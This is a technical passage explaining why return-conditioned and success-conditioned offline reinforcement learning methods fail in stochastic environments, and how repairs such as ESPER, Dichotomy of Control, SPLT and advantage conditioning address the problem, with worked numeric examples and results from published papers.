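Paster and colleagues tested return conditioning, conservative Q-learning and ESPER on the gambling game, Connect Four against a partly random opponent, and 2048. In 2048, the player slides numbered tiles to merge equal ones, and a new tile appears at random after each move.

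The return-conditioned agents consistently earned less than the requested return. Training on the whole dataset instead of 5% of it did not help, as the formula predicts, because the network would learn a flawed policy even from unlimited data. It is unclear how badly return conditioning did on Connect Four, because the results table gives a score of 0.8 and the accompanying text gives 0.2.

ESPER came close to the highest possible score on all three games and outperformed conservative Q-learning, so estimating values did not give the best result in these tests. Estimating values does avoid the error in the gambling game, where the averages of −5, −2.5 and 1 rank the three actions correctly.

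### Environments with only a little chance

Few environments are as random as a coin toss. In a typical robot simulation or warehouse, an action nearly always has its usual result. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a limit on how far return conditioning can fall short in such environments.

Suppose an episode has H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and the usual result of an action fails to occur with a probability of at most ε. Let α be the smallest probability, over the possible starting states, that a recorded episode earned the requested return. The program reduces the target by each reward it collects, as usual. Then

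requested return − average return obtained ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

Part of this shortfall comes from surprises while the agent is acting. Over H steps, the probability of at least one surprise is at most εH, and the agent can then lose at most the whole return, H, so this part of the shortfall is at most εH².

The remainder comes from recorded episodes that earned the requested return only because something unusual happened. The network imitates these along with the others. If unusual events occur once in 1,000 cases and the requested return once in 500, up to half of the examples of that return may be flukes. The ratio ε/α in the bound measures this risk at each step.

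In an episode of 10 steps with ε = 0.001, if one recorded episode in ten earned the requested return, the shortfall is at most 0.001 × 12 × 100 = 1.2 points out of a possible 10. If only one in a hundred did, the bound is 10.2 points, which is more than the agent could earn in the whole episode, so it guarantees nothing. The guarantee weakens as the requested return gets rarer, and high returns are usually rare in a log of mediocre behaviour.

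If ε is zero, the shortfall disappears, even if each episode starts in a random state. For a suitable request, a similar bound with 3 in place of 2 limits how far the agent falls below the best possible policy.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also show that the bound cannot be much tighter, using problems with a single decision. In one of them, the first action always returns 0.99, while the second returns 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. The log contains both actions equally often. Only the second action ever returned 1, so a request for 1 makes the network choose it every time and average 0.01 instead of the 0.99 it could have had. This happens even though the environment is almost deterministic, with the second action giving the same result 99 times in 100. A request for 0.99 would make the network choose the first action.

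In another of their examples, no request leads to the best policy. Suppose the log contains 10,000 decisions:

| Action | Times taken | Earned 1 | Earned 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 100 | 99 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Bad | 9,900 | 99 | 9,801 | 0.01 |

The operator can request a return of 1 or 0, the only two that occur. A request for 1 matches 99 good actions and 99 bad ones, because the log contains 99 times as many bad actions and a small fraction of them succeed by luck. The network therefore chooses each action half the time and earns 0.5 on average. A request for 0 almost always leads to the bad action.

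The result also gets worse as the good action gets rarer. If the log contained it only 50 times in 10,000, requesting a return of 1 would select it about a third of the time. Choosing the action with the higher estimated average return, 0.99 against 0.01, would select the good action in either log, provided that the few examples are enough to estimate its average. Still, conditioning can improve on the data considerably even when it misses the best policy. With the original log, requesting 1 gives an average return of 0.5, compared with about 0.02 in the data.

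### Why searching through futures has the same fault

The Trajectory Transformer's search can also select luck. Each future it samples includes both the robot's actions and the environment's responses, so a future can rank highly on predicted reward because the actions were good or because the responses were lucky.

Villaflor and colleagues call this optimism bias and compare three ways of handling the branches that the environment controls. Ordinary reinforcement learning averages over them, and robust reinforcement learning, which prepares for an adversary, assumes the worst. Beam search over whole trajectories comes close to assuming the best. Here is what each approach would do if the market route always earned 11, the bridge route earned 15 with the bridge down, and a raised bridge cut that to 3:

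| How the planner treats chance | Bridge goes up half the time | Bridge goes up one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Average | bridge worth 9; takes the market | bridge worth 13.8; takes the bridge |
| Worst case | bridge worth 3; takes the market | bridge worth 3; takes the market |
| Best case | bridge worth 15; takes the bridge | bridge worth 15; takes the bridge |

Suppose the program samples four futures for each route and the bridge goes up half the time. With probability 15/16, at least one of the bridge futures has the bridge down. That future scores 15 and ranks first, so the robot sets off for the bridge. The program never compares this future with the other three that start the same way.

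Sampling more futures makes this worse. If a lucky event happens one time in 100, a program that samples 10 futures for the action will include the event about 10% of the time, and one that samples 256 will include it about 92% of the time. Extra samples help the search find better actions, as they do in a deterministic environment, but in a stochastic one they also make it more likely to find lucky outcomes.

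Drawing the candidates from the log's distribution keeps the robot out of the canal but does not prevent this. The log contains many bridge trips without delay, so the model correctly treats such trips as likely. Replanning after each step also fails if the robot finds out about the boat only after committing to the crossing.

When the published version of the Trajectory Transformer searches for a plan, it fills in each next state with the most probable tokens, so it follows the most likely course of events instead of the luckiest one. This can also mislead, because the search would treat a bridge that goes up 40% of the time as always down.

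The same bias could affect a self-driving car. In an example from Villaflor and colleagues, the environment, not the car, determines whether traffic speeds through or slows to a stop. A planner that selects the best predicted future would presumably choose the one in which the road clears, and drive as if that were certain. Return conditioning does not obviously help, because a high target makes the car aggressive, a low one makes it cautious, and the correct choice depends on what the traffic does. Villaflor and colleagues attribute both problems to modeling states and actions together in one sequence model, which makes it hard to separate the policy's effect on the return from the world's.

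### Why the benchmarks hid the problem

The standard tests involve very little luck. Paster and colleagues point out that Atari games, like the walking robots, are deterministic or nearly so. An agent can solve a deterministic task by repeating a sequence of actions that worked before, so it doesn't matter whether the model has learned how to act well or only which recorded actions preceded a good result.

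The bound of Brandfonbrener and colleagues is zero in a deterministic task, which helps explain why Chen and colleagues found that requested and achieved returns matched so closely on the walking robots. Such a match shows that the method follows requests in that environment, but it is little evidence that the method would do so where chance matters.

An early result from TakeCover, the fireball game, did point to the problem. Asking for a higher return mostly failed to raise the average return, as we would expect from the formula if the high-scoring episodes in the store owed their scores to luck.

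Tasks outside the benchmarks usually contain more chance. Paster and colleagues mention conversations, driving and navigating an unknown environment. Some of the apparent randomness in such tasks comes from what the agent cannot observe. A boat heading for the bridge follows a fixed timetable, but if the log omits the timetable, the bridge appears to rise at random.

Adding chance to a benchmark does not always expose the fault. *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?* (2022) introduces Decision Diffuser, a diffusion model that generates plans for a requested return. Its performance drops as the environment becomes more random, and the paper attributes the drop to return conditioning. But value estimation had no clear advantage at the highest level of randomness tested, where conservative Q-learning scored 42.2, Diffuser 41.6 and Decision Diffuser 41.3, each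 with an uncertainty of about 5 points. Behaviour cloning scored 15.1.

Perhaps the added noise affected good and bad actions about equally, as in the example where a coin toss adds or subtracts 2 points on both routes. Such noise makes a task harder for every method without making the worse action look better. To distinguish the methods, a test needs some actions to be riskier than others, as in the gambling game, and a log with enough lucky gambles to mislead the model.

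## Does imitating successful behaviour always improve on the data?

Sometimes an operator cares about how often trips succeed rather than the average return. Suppose the customer needs each parcel within nine minutes, which corresponds to a return of at least 11. In the log of 300 trips, 100 of the 200 bridge trips and all 100 market trips were that fast. An engineer can discard the late trips and train the robot to imitate the other 200. Half of those went by the market, so the robot now takes the market half the time instead of a third, and its success rate rises from 67% to 75%.

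Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that when success is a yes-or-no event and the goal is to raise its rate, exactly imitating the successful trajectories never lowers that rate. The proof holds however random the environment is, whereas the guarantees for return conditioning require a nearly deterministic one.

### Why the success rate cannot fall

A perfectly trained imitator of the successful trajectories has the policy

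π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

Here π₀ is the behaviour policy, Q(s, a) is the probability of success after action a in state s, and V(s) is the probability of success from s under π₀. The formula is the one for return conditioning, with "success" in place of "a return of exactly f".

| Route | Share in the log | Success rate | Success rate ÷ average | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
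| Bridge | 2/3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1/2 |
| Market | 1/3 | 1 | 1.5 | 1/2 |

An action's advantage is Q − V, which averages zero under the old policy π₀. The new policy changes each action's probability by π₀ × advantage / V, so the average advantage becomes the sum of π₀ × (advantage)² / V over the actions. This sum cannot be negative because the advantages are squared.

So if the robot makes one choice with the new policy and all later choices with the old one, its expected return from every state is at least as high as if it used the old policy throughout. Making the second choice with the new policy too cannot lower the expected return, because this result holds in every state that the first choice can lead to. The same reasoning covers the third choice, and so on to the end of the episode.

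The theorem applies only if success is possible from every state. In the town with one-way streets, no recorded trip from the depot succeeded, so a model that uses the whole history has no successful trip to imitate there. Russo also notes that if several policies produced the log, the state may have to include the history.

### Three equal quantities

Russo also works out exactly how large the improvement is. At each state, three quantities are equal:

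- **Relative improvement:** the gain in success probability from making the present choice with the new policy, divided by the old success probability. For the robot this is (0.75 − 0.667) / 0.667 = 0.125.
- **Size of the policy change:** for each action, the squared change in its probability divided by its old probability, summed over the actions. Statisticians know this as the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. The robot's two probabilities each change by 1/6, which gives 1/24 + 1/12 = 0.125.
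- **Action-influence:** the variance of the success rates across the behaviour policy's actions, divided by the square of their average. The robot's variance is 1/18 and its squared average is 4/9, which again gives 0.125.

When an episode has several steps, the total improvement from a state is at least this large, because later choices improve as well.

The equality implies that success conditioning improves the policy very little when the action-influence is small, which Russo illustrates with two slot-machine arms. One pays out with probability 0.495 and the other with probability 0.505, and the behaviour policy pulls them equally often, so the action-influence is 0.0001. Among the successful pulls, 49.5% used the first arm and 50.5% the second, so the new policy pulls the arms with those probabilities. The success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.50005. Always pulling the better arm would give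 0.505, so success conditioning closes only 1% of the gap.

More data would not help, because 0.50005 is the result with unlimited data. A method that estimated each arm's success rate would need some tens of thousands of pulls to tell the arms apart, but it could then choose the better one every time. Action-influence is also zero if the behaviour policy always takes the same action, because the data then contains no alternatives to select.

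Russo shows that success conditioning solves the same type of problem as TRPO, a policy gradient method that seeks the largest improvement within a limited distance of the old policy. TRPO's user sets the limit, whereas in success conditioning the action-influence in the data determines it. Success conditioning also measures distance by χ² divergence, which restricts rare actions more than the more usual Kullback–Leibler divergence does. For example, if the behaviour policy takes an action once in 10,000 times and the limit is 1, the new policy could take that action about 1% of the time under χ², and about 15% of the time if the limit applied to its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the behaviour policy.

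An engineer can use the equality to estimate the improvement without new trips, by comparing the old and new networks' action probabilities at the states in successful trajectories. If the probabilities hardly differ, training has achieved very little. How well this works for large networks is an open question.

### How the theorem fits with the harm done by luck

The same log of 300 trips produced a bad policy when the operator requested a return of 15. That request is also a yes-or-no criterion, so Russo's theorem applies to it. Training raises the success rate, the share of trips that earn exactly 15, from about 37% to about 46%, but it lowers the average return from 9.8 to 9.2. The operator wanted a return of 15 only as a sign of good driving.

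In the gambling game, imitating the players who won 5 points raises the share of games that earn 5 from one in six to one in two, but lowers the average payoff to −5.

Success conditioning does not remove luck from the training data. The bridge was down on every successful bridge trip, but the trained robot will find it raised half the time, so its success rate is 75% and not 100%. The luck does no harm because a risky action is kept in the data only as often as it succeeds. The engineer discarded the late bridge trips, but they still count against the bridge by lowering its share of the successful trips.

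### Turning graded returns into yes-or-no labels

Russo extends the guarantee to ordinary returns by rescaling them to lie between 0 and 1 and randomly labelling each episode a success with probability equal to its rescaled return. A policy's success rate then equals its average rescaled return, so raising the success rate also raises the average return.

In the gambling game, payoffs run from −15 to 5, so the rescaled payoff is (payoff + 15) / 20. For 600 games, 200 with each action, the expected labels are as follows:

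| Action | Payoffs | Probability of a success label | Average | Successes in 200 games | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large bet | 5 or −15 | 1 or 0 | 0.5 | 100 | 26% |
| Small bet | 1 or −6 | 0.8 or 0.45 | 0.625 | 125 | 32% |
| Safe choice | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 160 | 42% |

The average payoff rises from −2.17 to −1.69. The improvement is small, but unlike requesting a return of 5, this method cannot make the average payoff worse. Requesting a return of 1 did much better, at −0.17, but an operator who has only the log cannot be sure of picking a request that works this well.

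The rescaling also affects the size of the improvement. Suppose a loss of 100 were possible in principle, so the engineer rescaled payoffs using the range −100 to 5. All three actions would then have success rates above 0.9, the action-influence would shrink, and the average payoff would improve only to −2.10.

### Return thresholds

Engineers more often count an episode as a success if its return exceeds a threshold, which is close to what percentile cloning does. A threshold can speed up improvement because it separates good actions from mediocre ones more sharply.

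Russo demonstrates this with 100 slot-machine arms. Ninety-nine are volatile, with an average reward of 0.5 but most individual rewards near 0 or near 1. One special arm reliably pays about 0.9. The behaviour policy pulls all the arms equally often. Russo varies the volatile arms a little, but if all of them had the middle shape in his range, a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 0.5, the results would be:

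| What counts as success | Share of pulls on the special arm | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| (the log itself) | 1.0% | 0.504 |
| Random label matching the reward | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Reward above 0.85 | 3.1% | 0.512 |
| Reward above 0.99 | 0.2% | 0.501 |

The special arm's reward exceeds 0.85 on about 80% of pulls, compared with about 25% for a volatile arm, so a threshold of 0.85 strongly favours the special arm. But its reward exceeds 0.99 on only about 1.5% of pulls, compared with about 6% for a volatile arm. A threshold of 0.99 therefore favours the volatile arms, which have a worse average reward, and the policy's average reward falls below the log's.

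For any substitute criterion, Russo proves that the improvement at a state, compared with the improvement from faithful labels, is

√(substitute's action-influence / faithful action-influence) × correlation

With the threshold at 0.85, the correlation between the actions' advantages under the substitute and real objectives is 1, and the greater action-influence makes the improvement about 2.7 times as large. With the threshold at 0.99, the correlation is −1, so the action-influence worsens performance on the real objective.

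Choosing a good threshold therefore takes some knowledge of which actions have high averages. An engineer could get this from test runs or by estimating the averages from the log, but with good estimates they could pick the best action directly.

### Repeating the procedure on fresh data

One round of success conditioning may achieve little, but the engineer can deploy the new policy, collect new trajectories and train again. For a single decision, k rounds multiply each action's original probability by its success rate to the power k, then rescale the results to sum to 1. In the gambling game with faithful labels, ten rounds raise the share of safe choices to 91% and the average payoff to about 0.68. With Russo's two arms, it takes 110 rounds for the better arm to get 90% of the pulls.

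Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that repeating the exact update eventually reaches the best policy that uses only actions the first policy takes. Their update multiplies each action's probability by its expected return, so the result also covers rewards that arrive at every step. An action that the first policy never takes keeps a probability of zero. They point out that reward-weighted regression, an older algorithm, makes the same update, and that another group had already proved that it converges. That proof did not include an estimate of how many rounds convergence takes.

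For single decisions, the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the precision required, although it also grows as the best two actions get closer in value. The bound for longer tasks is much weaker. Suppose each later reward counts for 10% less than the one before, and the best initial action in the worst state has a value of 0.5 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. To get within 0.1 of the best policy, the bound allows more than 10⁹⁷ rounds. Brun and Sun describe it as a worst-case limit and expect that typical problems may need far fewer rounds, but they still call their rates slow. For value iteration, a standard form of dynamic programming, the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the precision required.

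Brun and Sun see this slowness as an advantage, because the policy never changes abruptly and keeps trying every action it started with. That holds only for exact updates. With a finite batch of trajectories, a good action that by chance doesn't appear among the successes drops out of the training data, and nothing in the method makes the agent try it again.

Repeated success conditioning is also related to ordinary reinforcement learning. Russo shows that if the engineer collects new trajectories after every update to the network, the procedure becomes REINFORCE, the classic policy gradient algorithm, apart from the size of each step. Taking many training steps on each batch requires fewer trajectories, and the network then moves towards a fixed target, the policy that imitates that batch's successes.

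### When the agent learns several goals at once

Upside-down reinforcement learning also retrains on fresh data, but trains one network to follow many commands. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) proves that this can make an agent worse.

Their example involves only one decision. Suppose the delivery robot serves a north customer and a south customer, who order equally often. The north road leads to the north customer with probability 0.6, and otherwise a diversion sends the robot south. The south road leads to the south customer with probability 0.6, and otherwise a diversion sends the robot north. The best policy takes the road that matches the order and succeeds 60% of the time.

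The engineer then retrains the robot on that policy's own trips, labelling each with the place where the robot ended up. Of the trips that ended in the north, 60% took the north road and 40% took the south road and met a diversion. When the retrained robot gets an order from the north, it takes the north road only 60% of the time, so its success rate is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Further rounds leave it at 0.52, however much data the engineer collects. A robot that started by choosing roads at random would also reach 0.52, up from 0.50.

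The problem comes from pooling the trips. For each customer, training multiplies the same policy, averaged over both kinds of order, by success rates of 0.6 and 0.4. To send the robot the right way on nearly every order, this shared policy would have to choose the north road almost always for northern orders and the south road almost always for southern ones, and it can't do both. Štrupl and colleagues prove that the same conflict arises whenever, one step from the end, two goals have no best action in common and every action has some chance of reaching either goal.

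Russo's theorem still holds in this example. The pooled trips reach the north customer half the time, and the retrained robot reaches that customer 52% of the time when asked to. The robot improves on the mixture that produced the log, but not on the specialised behaviour within it.

Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, describe each round as an averaging step followed by an improvement step. The improvement step always helps, but the averaging step can lower performance by more than the improvement step raises it. In one of their examples the final policies earn about 13% less than the initial ones, and they prove that in some environments every further round makes the agent worse. Averaging does no harm when the goals lead the agent through different states, and it can help when they call for similar actions, because the agent then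 has more examples of each action.

If the operator cares about only one goal, requesting only that goal during data collection removes the averaging step, and exact updates then lead to the best policy. For several goals, Eysenbach and colleagues train a second network to imitate all the pooled behaviour. They divide the goal-directed network's probabilities by the second network's, then multiply by the old policy for that goal. For the north order, the division gives 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for the north road and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for the south road. After the multiplication, a robot that already takes the north road every time keeps doing so.

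On a standard set of goal-reaching tasks, this correction improved the median result by only 3%. The median improvement was 149% when Eysenbach and colleagues skewed the tasks towards certain actions, and 62% when they skewed them towards certain goals. They suspect that the standard tasks happened to be easy for the uncorrected method because the data for those tasks is spread evenly over actions and goals.

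Imitating success also works well in nearly deterministic environments. If each road led to the right customer 99% of the time, the retrained robot would succeed 98% of the time, against a best possible 99%. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for environments with finitely many states and actions. Upside-down reinforcement learning finds the best policy in a deterministic environment, and after any fixed number of rounds its success rate stays close to the best if the environment is close enough to deterministic. When the rounds continue forever, the paper proves this only in special cases, such as when the deterministic environment has a single best policy. It also gives an example of a non-deterministic environment in which a tiny change in the odds makes the success rate jump.

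They treat the Decision Transformer as one round of this procedure, and the Online Decision Transformer, which keeps collecting and learning from new episodes, as many rounds with an added preference for varied actions. When they represent that preference by mixing a little random behaviour into every update, they can analyse endless repetition without the special cases. The random behaviour presumably helps because it keeps any action's probability from shrinking to zero.

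All these proofs assume exact training on unlimited data, so learning errors do not explain why their conclusions differ. Imitating successful behaviour is certain to improve on the data when the success label matches the operator's objective and the policy being improved is the one that produced the data. Requesting exact returns in a random environment violates the first condition and pooling several goals violates the second, and upside-down reinforcement learning does both.

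### Training language models on their own successes

Developers of language models use success conditioning widely. They have a model write many answers to each question, keep the ones a grader approves, and train the model on those. Russo counts this among the core steps in preparing models such as Llama 3 after their initial training. A related method, STaR, trains a model on the chains of reasoning that led it to correct answers.

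In this setting, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, so the model's choice completely determines the next state. Exact imitation of the approved answers would therefore reproduce them in the same proportions. If a model answers a question correctly 2% of the time, exact success conditioning would make it answer correctly every time. The tiny improvement seen with the two slot-machine arms cannot occur here, because it arose from payoffs that depended on chance.

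The theorem does not cover how well the improvement carries over to new questions, which real networks also have to answer. Most of the approved answers also come from questions the model finds easy. If it solves one question 90% of the time and another 1% of the time, the training data contains 90 answers to the first for each answer to the second.

Russo shows that the trained model's success rate differs from the exact imitator's by at most √(MΔ/2), where Δ is the trained model's excess prediction error summed over a whole answer. M is the largest ratio of any state's frequency in the successful trajectories to its frequency when the exact imitator runs. For plain text M is 1, so an excess error of 0.02 changes the success rate by at most 10 percentage points.

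Luck can still enter through the grader. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are right and a careless grader approves 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Then 79% of the approved answers are right, so training on them helps. Consistent mistakes are worse. Suppose 5% of the answers are wrong but written in a polished style that the grader always approves. One round of training on approved answers raises the share of right answers from 30% to 70%, but also raises the share of polished wrong ones from 5% to 13%. If a whole answer counts as one action, the polished wrong answers outnumber the right ones after 18 rounds because the grader approves them more reliably, and the approval rate rises throughout.

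Guessing has a similar effect when the grader checks only the final answer. Suppose a model answering four-option multiple-choice questions reasons soundly 40% of the time and otherwise guesses after faulty reasoning. It gets 55% of the questions right, and 27% of those right answers follow faulty reasoning. With only two options, that share would be 43%. If training taught the model to reason soundly as often as its right four-option answers do, its success rate on new questions would rise from 55% to about 80%. But it would still reason faultily on more than a quarter of questions, and get only one in four of those right.

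Transitions depend on chance again when the model uses tools. Suppose a model searches the web, finds the document it needs one time in ten, and succeeds only when it does. Every successful trajectory then contains the document, but the trained model will find it in only a tenth of its attempts. M is therefore 10, and the same excess error of 0.02 could change the success rate by up to 32 percentage points. The training data also contains no examples of what to do when the search fails.

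## Can the failure be repaired by conditioning on something other than the return?

A return depends on both the agent's actions and chance. Several research groups still train a network to imitate recorded actions given a label, but they replace the return with a label that reflects the agent's choices and not chance.

In the gambling game, an engineer could do this by hand by labeling each of the 600 games with the average payoff of the action the player took, instead of the payoff the player happened to get. Every large bet gets −5, every small bet −2.5 and every safe choice 1. The highest label in the log is now 1, and only safe choices have it, so a network asked for 1 always makes the safe choice.

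This is easy because the game has one decision and three actions. In a long episode, almost no sequence of events occurs twice, so it isn't obvious which episodes to average over. The repairs differ mainly in how they solve that problem.

### ESPER

*You Can't Count on Luck* proposes a three-phase repair, ESPER, which sorts trajectories into clusters. Each cluster should look like the log of a single policy with ordinary luck.

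In the first phase, one network reads each trajectory and assigns it to a cluster. An action predictor then uses the state and the cluster to predict what the agent did, and a dynamics model uses the history, the latest action and the cluster to predict the next state. The clustering network minimises

−β₁ × log p(action | state, cluster) + β₂ × log p(next state | history, cluster)

where β₁ and β₂ are weights that the engineer sets. The loss falls when the cluster helps to predict the agent's actions and rises when it helps to predict the world's responses. The dynamics model trains against the clustering network, using any hint in the cluster that improves its predictions.

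Take the delivery robot's log of 300 trips, and suppose it records whether the robot found the bridge up.

| Way of clustering | Does the cluster help to predict the route? | Does it help to predict the bridge? |
|---|---|---|
| All trips together | no | no |
| Trips that earned 15, and the rest | a little | yes |
| Bridge trips, and market trips | yes | no |

Only the last clustering does well on both terms. A cluster can also contain behaviour that responds to chance events, such as heading for the bridge and turning back if it is up, because turning back is the robot's choice.

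In the second phase, another network learns the average return of each cluster, here 9 for the bridge trips and 11.4 for the market trips. The third phase is ordinary return-conditioned training with these averages as labels. A request for 11.4, the highest label in the log, now sends the robot to the market every time.

In the paper's three games of chance, where 1 is the best possible average, ESPER scored 1.0 in the gambling game, 0.99 in Connect Four and 0.81 in 2048. Conservative Q-learning scored 1.0, 0.61 and 0.70 in the same games, and a small return-conditioned network scored −0.05, 0.24 and 0.56. The small network's low Connect Four score suggests that the lower of the two conflicting scores for the return-conditioned transformer in that game is the right one.

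The Connect Four opponent plays perfectly, except that one time in five it fails to block the rightmost column. Half of the log comes from a player who usually makes the best move, and half from a player who only ever fills the rightmost column. Conditioning on the return doesn't separate the two players' wins, because both earn a return of 1, but the players' average returns differ.

ESPER's results also followed the requests. In 2048, the operator could set the win rate anywhere from about 30% to 80%. Training on all 5 million steps instead of 5% of them brought the results closer to the requests, whereas extra data had not helped return conditioning. In several training runs on the gambling game, agents whose clusters helped the dynamics model predict performed worse, as the theory predicts.

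In a deterministic environment, the dynamics model can predict the next state without knowing the trajectory's cluster. The best clustering then gives each trajectory its own cluster, and ESPER becomes plain return conditioning. On the nine walking and running logs, it averaged 64.2, against 62.7 for the Decision Transformer in the same tests. Like return conditioning, it presumably can't stitch together parts of different trajectories.

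Paster and colleagues list several limits of their method. If the dynamics model is too weak to detect the effects of luck, the clusters can still depend on luck. Training two networks against each other is sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and the same log can be clustered in many ways, so results vary between runs. They also tuned the number of clusters and the weight β₁ separately for each game.

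An early draft of their theory contained an error, which Yang and colleagues found with a small counterexample. Suppose a robot turns left or right at two successive junctions and reaches the second one whichever way it turns at the first. One cluster contains the trips left-left and right-right, and the other contains left-right and right-left. A network with no memory, trained on the first cluster, turns each way half the time at both junctions, so half its trips belong to the other cluster. The corrected theorem requires a policy that remembers the history. In practice, networks without memory did as well as networks with memory on the three games.

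### Dichotomy of Control

Yang and colleagues object that ESPER can still merge different behaviours. If passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right both average 10 points, a request for 10 matches both, and the network may mix them. Their method, Dichotomy of Control, conditions the policy on a description of the behaviour itself.

During training, an encoder network reads the next 20 steps of a recorded trajectory and compresses them into a code, z. The policy learns to predict each action from the history, the state and z. Without further restrictions, z could reveal that the bridge will stay down. Yang and colleagues therefore require, at every step,

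MI(reward; z | history, state, action) = 0

MI(next state; z | history, state, action) = 0

MI stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity helps to predict another. The code z is allowed to reveal that the player will make the large bet, but not that the bet will win. To enforce this, another network is trained to distinguish the recorded reward and next state from ones drawn at random from the log, and the encoder is penalized to the extent that z makes this easier.

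Older methods limit the total information about the future in such a code. Yang and colleagues call this a "lose-lose" trade-off, because a tight limit also removes information about the agent's actions and a loose one leaves in information about luck.

The trained policy needs a code for the future before that future has happened, so two more networks are used to find one. The first generates codes that are plausible for the starting state, and the second, a value function, predicts the return for each code. The program samples many codes and gives the policy the one with the highest predicted return, so the operator doesn't have to choose a target return.

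Yang and colleagues prove that the agent's average return then equals the value function's prediction. The proof resembles that of the theorem on achievable goals. Given z, the policy's choices match those in the log because it learned them there, and the world's responses match because z contains no information about them. The guarantee assumes exact training and a log that reflects the environment's true probabilities. It also covers only whether the agent earns, on average, what the value function predicts. If no code describes the best policy, the agent won't find it, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not solve stitching.

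The result extends to policies without memory in environments where the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. The two-junction example shows why. The memoryless robot makes trips that are missing from its cluster, but at each junction it turns each way as often as the trips in the cluster did, so its average return is the same as theirs.

The experiments cover three kinds of chance:

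- **Random rewards.** Yang and colleagues use two slot-machine arms, a good one that pays with probability 1 − p and a bad one that pays with probability p. The log contains the good arm only a fraction p of the time, as in the log of 10,000 decisions for which no request worked. With p = 0.1, return conditioning again earns only 0.5, against a possible 0.9. Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible result for every p from 0.1 to 0.5, using 1,000 recorded pulls.
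- **Random movement.** In FrozenLake, an agent crosses ice and sometimes slips sideways. The logs came from a trained agent whose actions the researchers replaced with random ones 30%, 50% or 70% of the time. At 30% all the methods did about equally well. At 50% Dichotomy of Control led at every level of slipperiness, and at 70% the Decision Transformer was hardly better than plain imitation.
- **Noisy robots.** With random disturbances added to the actions of simulated robots, Dichotomy of Control generally beat the Decision Transformer, most clearly on the harder robots such as HalfCheetah and Humanoid.

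The comparison on the noisy robots may be biased toward Dichotomy of Control, which chose its code with a value function, while the Decision Transformer got one fixed target per robot, such as 6000 for HalfCheetah. A lower target might have worked better on the noisy robots. On the slot machines, however, changing the target could not have fixed return conditioning.

### Planning for the world's bad responses

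Villaflor and colleagues repair the Trajectory Transformer's search instead of changing what the model is conditioned on. Their method, SPLT, replaces the single model of states and actions with a policy model that predicts the agent's actions and a world model that predicts states, rewards and returns. Each model receives its own short code. In driving, the policy code might represent whether the agent follows the car ahead closely or keeps its distance, and the world code whether that car brakes or drives on.

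Each code has at most four binary digits, so there are at most 16 policy codes and 16 world codes. The program predicts a future for every pair, up to 256. It finds the worst predicted return for each policy code, picks the one whose worst return is highest, takes the first action and plans again. In the robot's town, the worst return is 3 by the bridge and 11 by the market, so the program chooses the market. Since a code stays fixed for the whole plan, a longer plan doesn't add more futures.

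Villaflor and colleagues tested SPLT on three driving tasks. In the simplest, the agent's car follows another, which is equally likely to brake hard at the last moment or speed away. The agent earns points for distance and loses 100 for a crash. The other two tasks, NoCrash and Leaderboard, use the CARLA driving simulator. NoCrash takes place in heavy traffic in a town that is not in the training data, and the Leaderboard routes add manoeuvres such as lane changes.

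| Method | Car following: return | Car following: trips without a crash | NoCrash: success | Leaderboard: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPLT | 78.5 | 100% | 96.3% | 68.5 |
| Decision Transformer, highest return in the log | 28.5 | 50% | 92.0% | 63.4 |
| Decision Transformer, target tuned by hand | 73.4 | 100% | 96.0% | 70.4 |
| Trajectory Transformer | 58.8 | 100% | 89.0% | 55.7 |
| Behaviour cloning | 58.0 | 100% | 95.3% | 51.7 |
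| Implicit Q-learning | not tested | not tested | 99.0% | 66.5 |
| Best controller behind the data | 78.6 | 100% | 100% | 70.1 |

In the car-following task, the Decision Transformer with the highest target crashed every time the other car braked, while SPLT nearly matched the best controller in the log. SPLT's advantage shrank in the simulator, where implicit Q-learning did better on NoCrash and the hand-tuned Decision Transformer scored slightly higher on Leaderboard. Tuning its target required test drives, though, and Villaflor and colleagues found the best targets quite arbitrary.

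The drawback of planning for the worst case is that the planner weights all world codes equally, however rare the events behind them, so it avoids the bridge even if the bridge goes up only one day in ten. That much caution may be right for a car.

Yang and colleagues doubt that SPLT removes luck at all. Its training only weakly limits what the codes contain, so a policy code can record how the traffic behaved as well as how the driver did. A code that appears to mean "keep your speed" may partly mean "the road cleared". Trying each policy code against every world code should expose some of these cases.

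### Conditioning on advantage

Kumar and colleagues (2019) tried advantage labels computed from the return the agent happened to get, so the labels still contained luck. *ACT* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces the Advantage-Conditioned Transformer, which instead uses an estimate of the action's average return.

The value of the depot is 9.8, the average over all 300 trips in the log. The bridge route averages 9 and the market route 11.4, so every bridge trip is labeled −0.8 and every market trip 1.6, whatever the boats did that day. The 2019 labels would have given the 100 fast bridge trips 5.2.

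Two networks first learn value functions from the log by dynamic programming, one for states (V) and one for actions in states (Q). The program then labels every recorded action with its estimated advantage, and a transformer learns to predict the action from the history, the state and the advantage. A separate network, trained alongside, predicts the highest advantage available in each state, and the transformer uses that prediction as its advantage input when the agent runs.

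That last network uses expectile regression, which penalises errors in one direction more than in the other. Gao and colleagues use a setting of 0.98, which penalises underestimates 49 times as heavily as overestimates of the same size, so the prediction ends up near the top of the recorded range. At a setting of 0.5, the method predicts the ordinary average.

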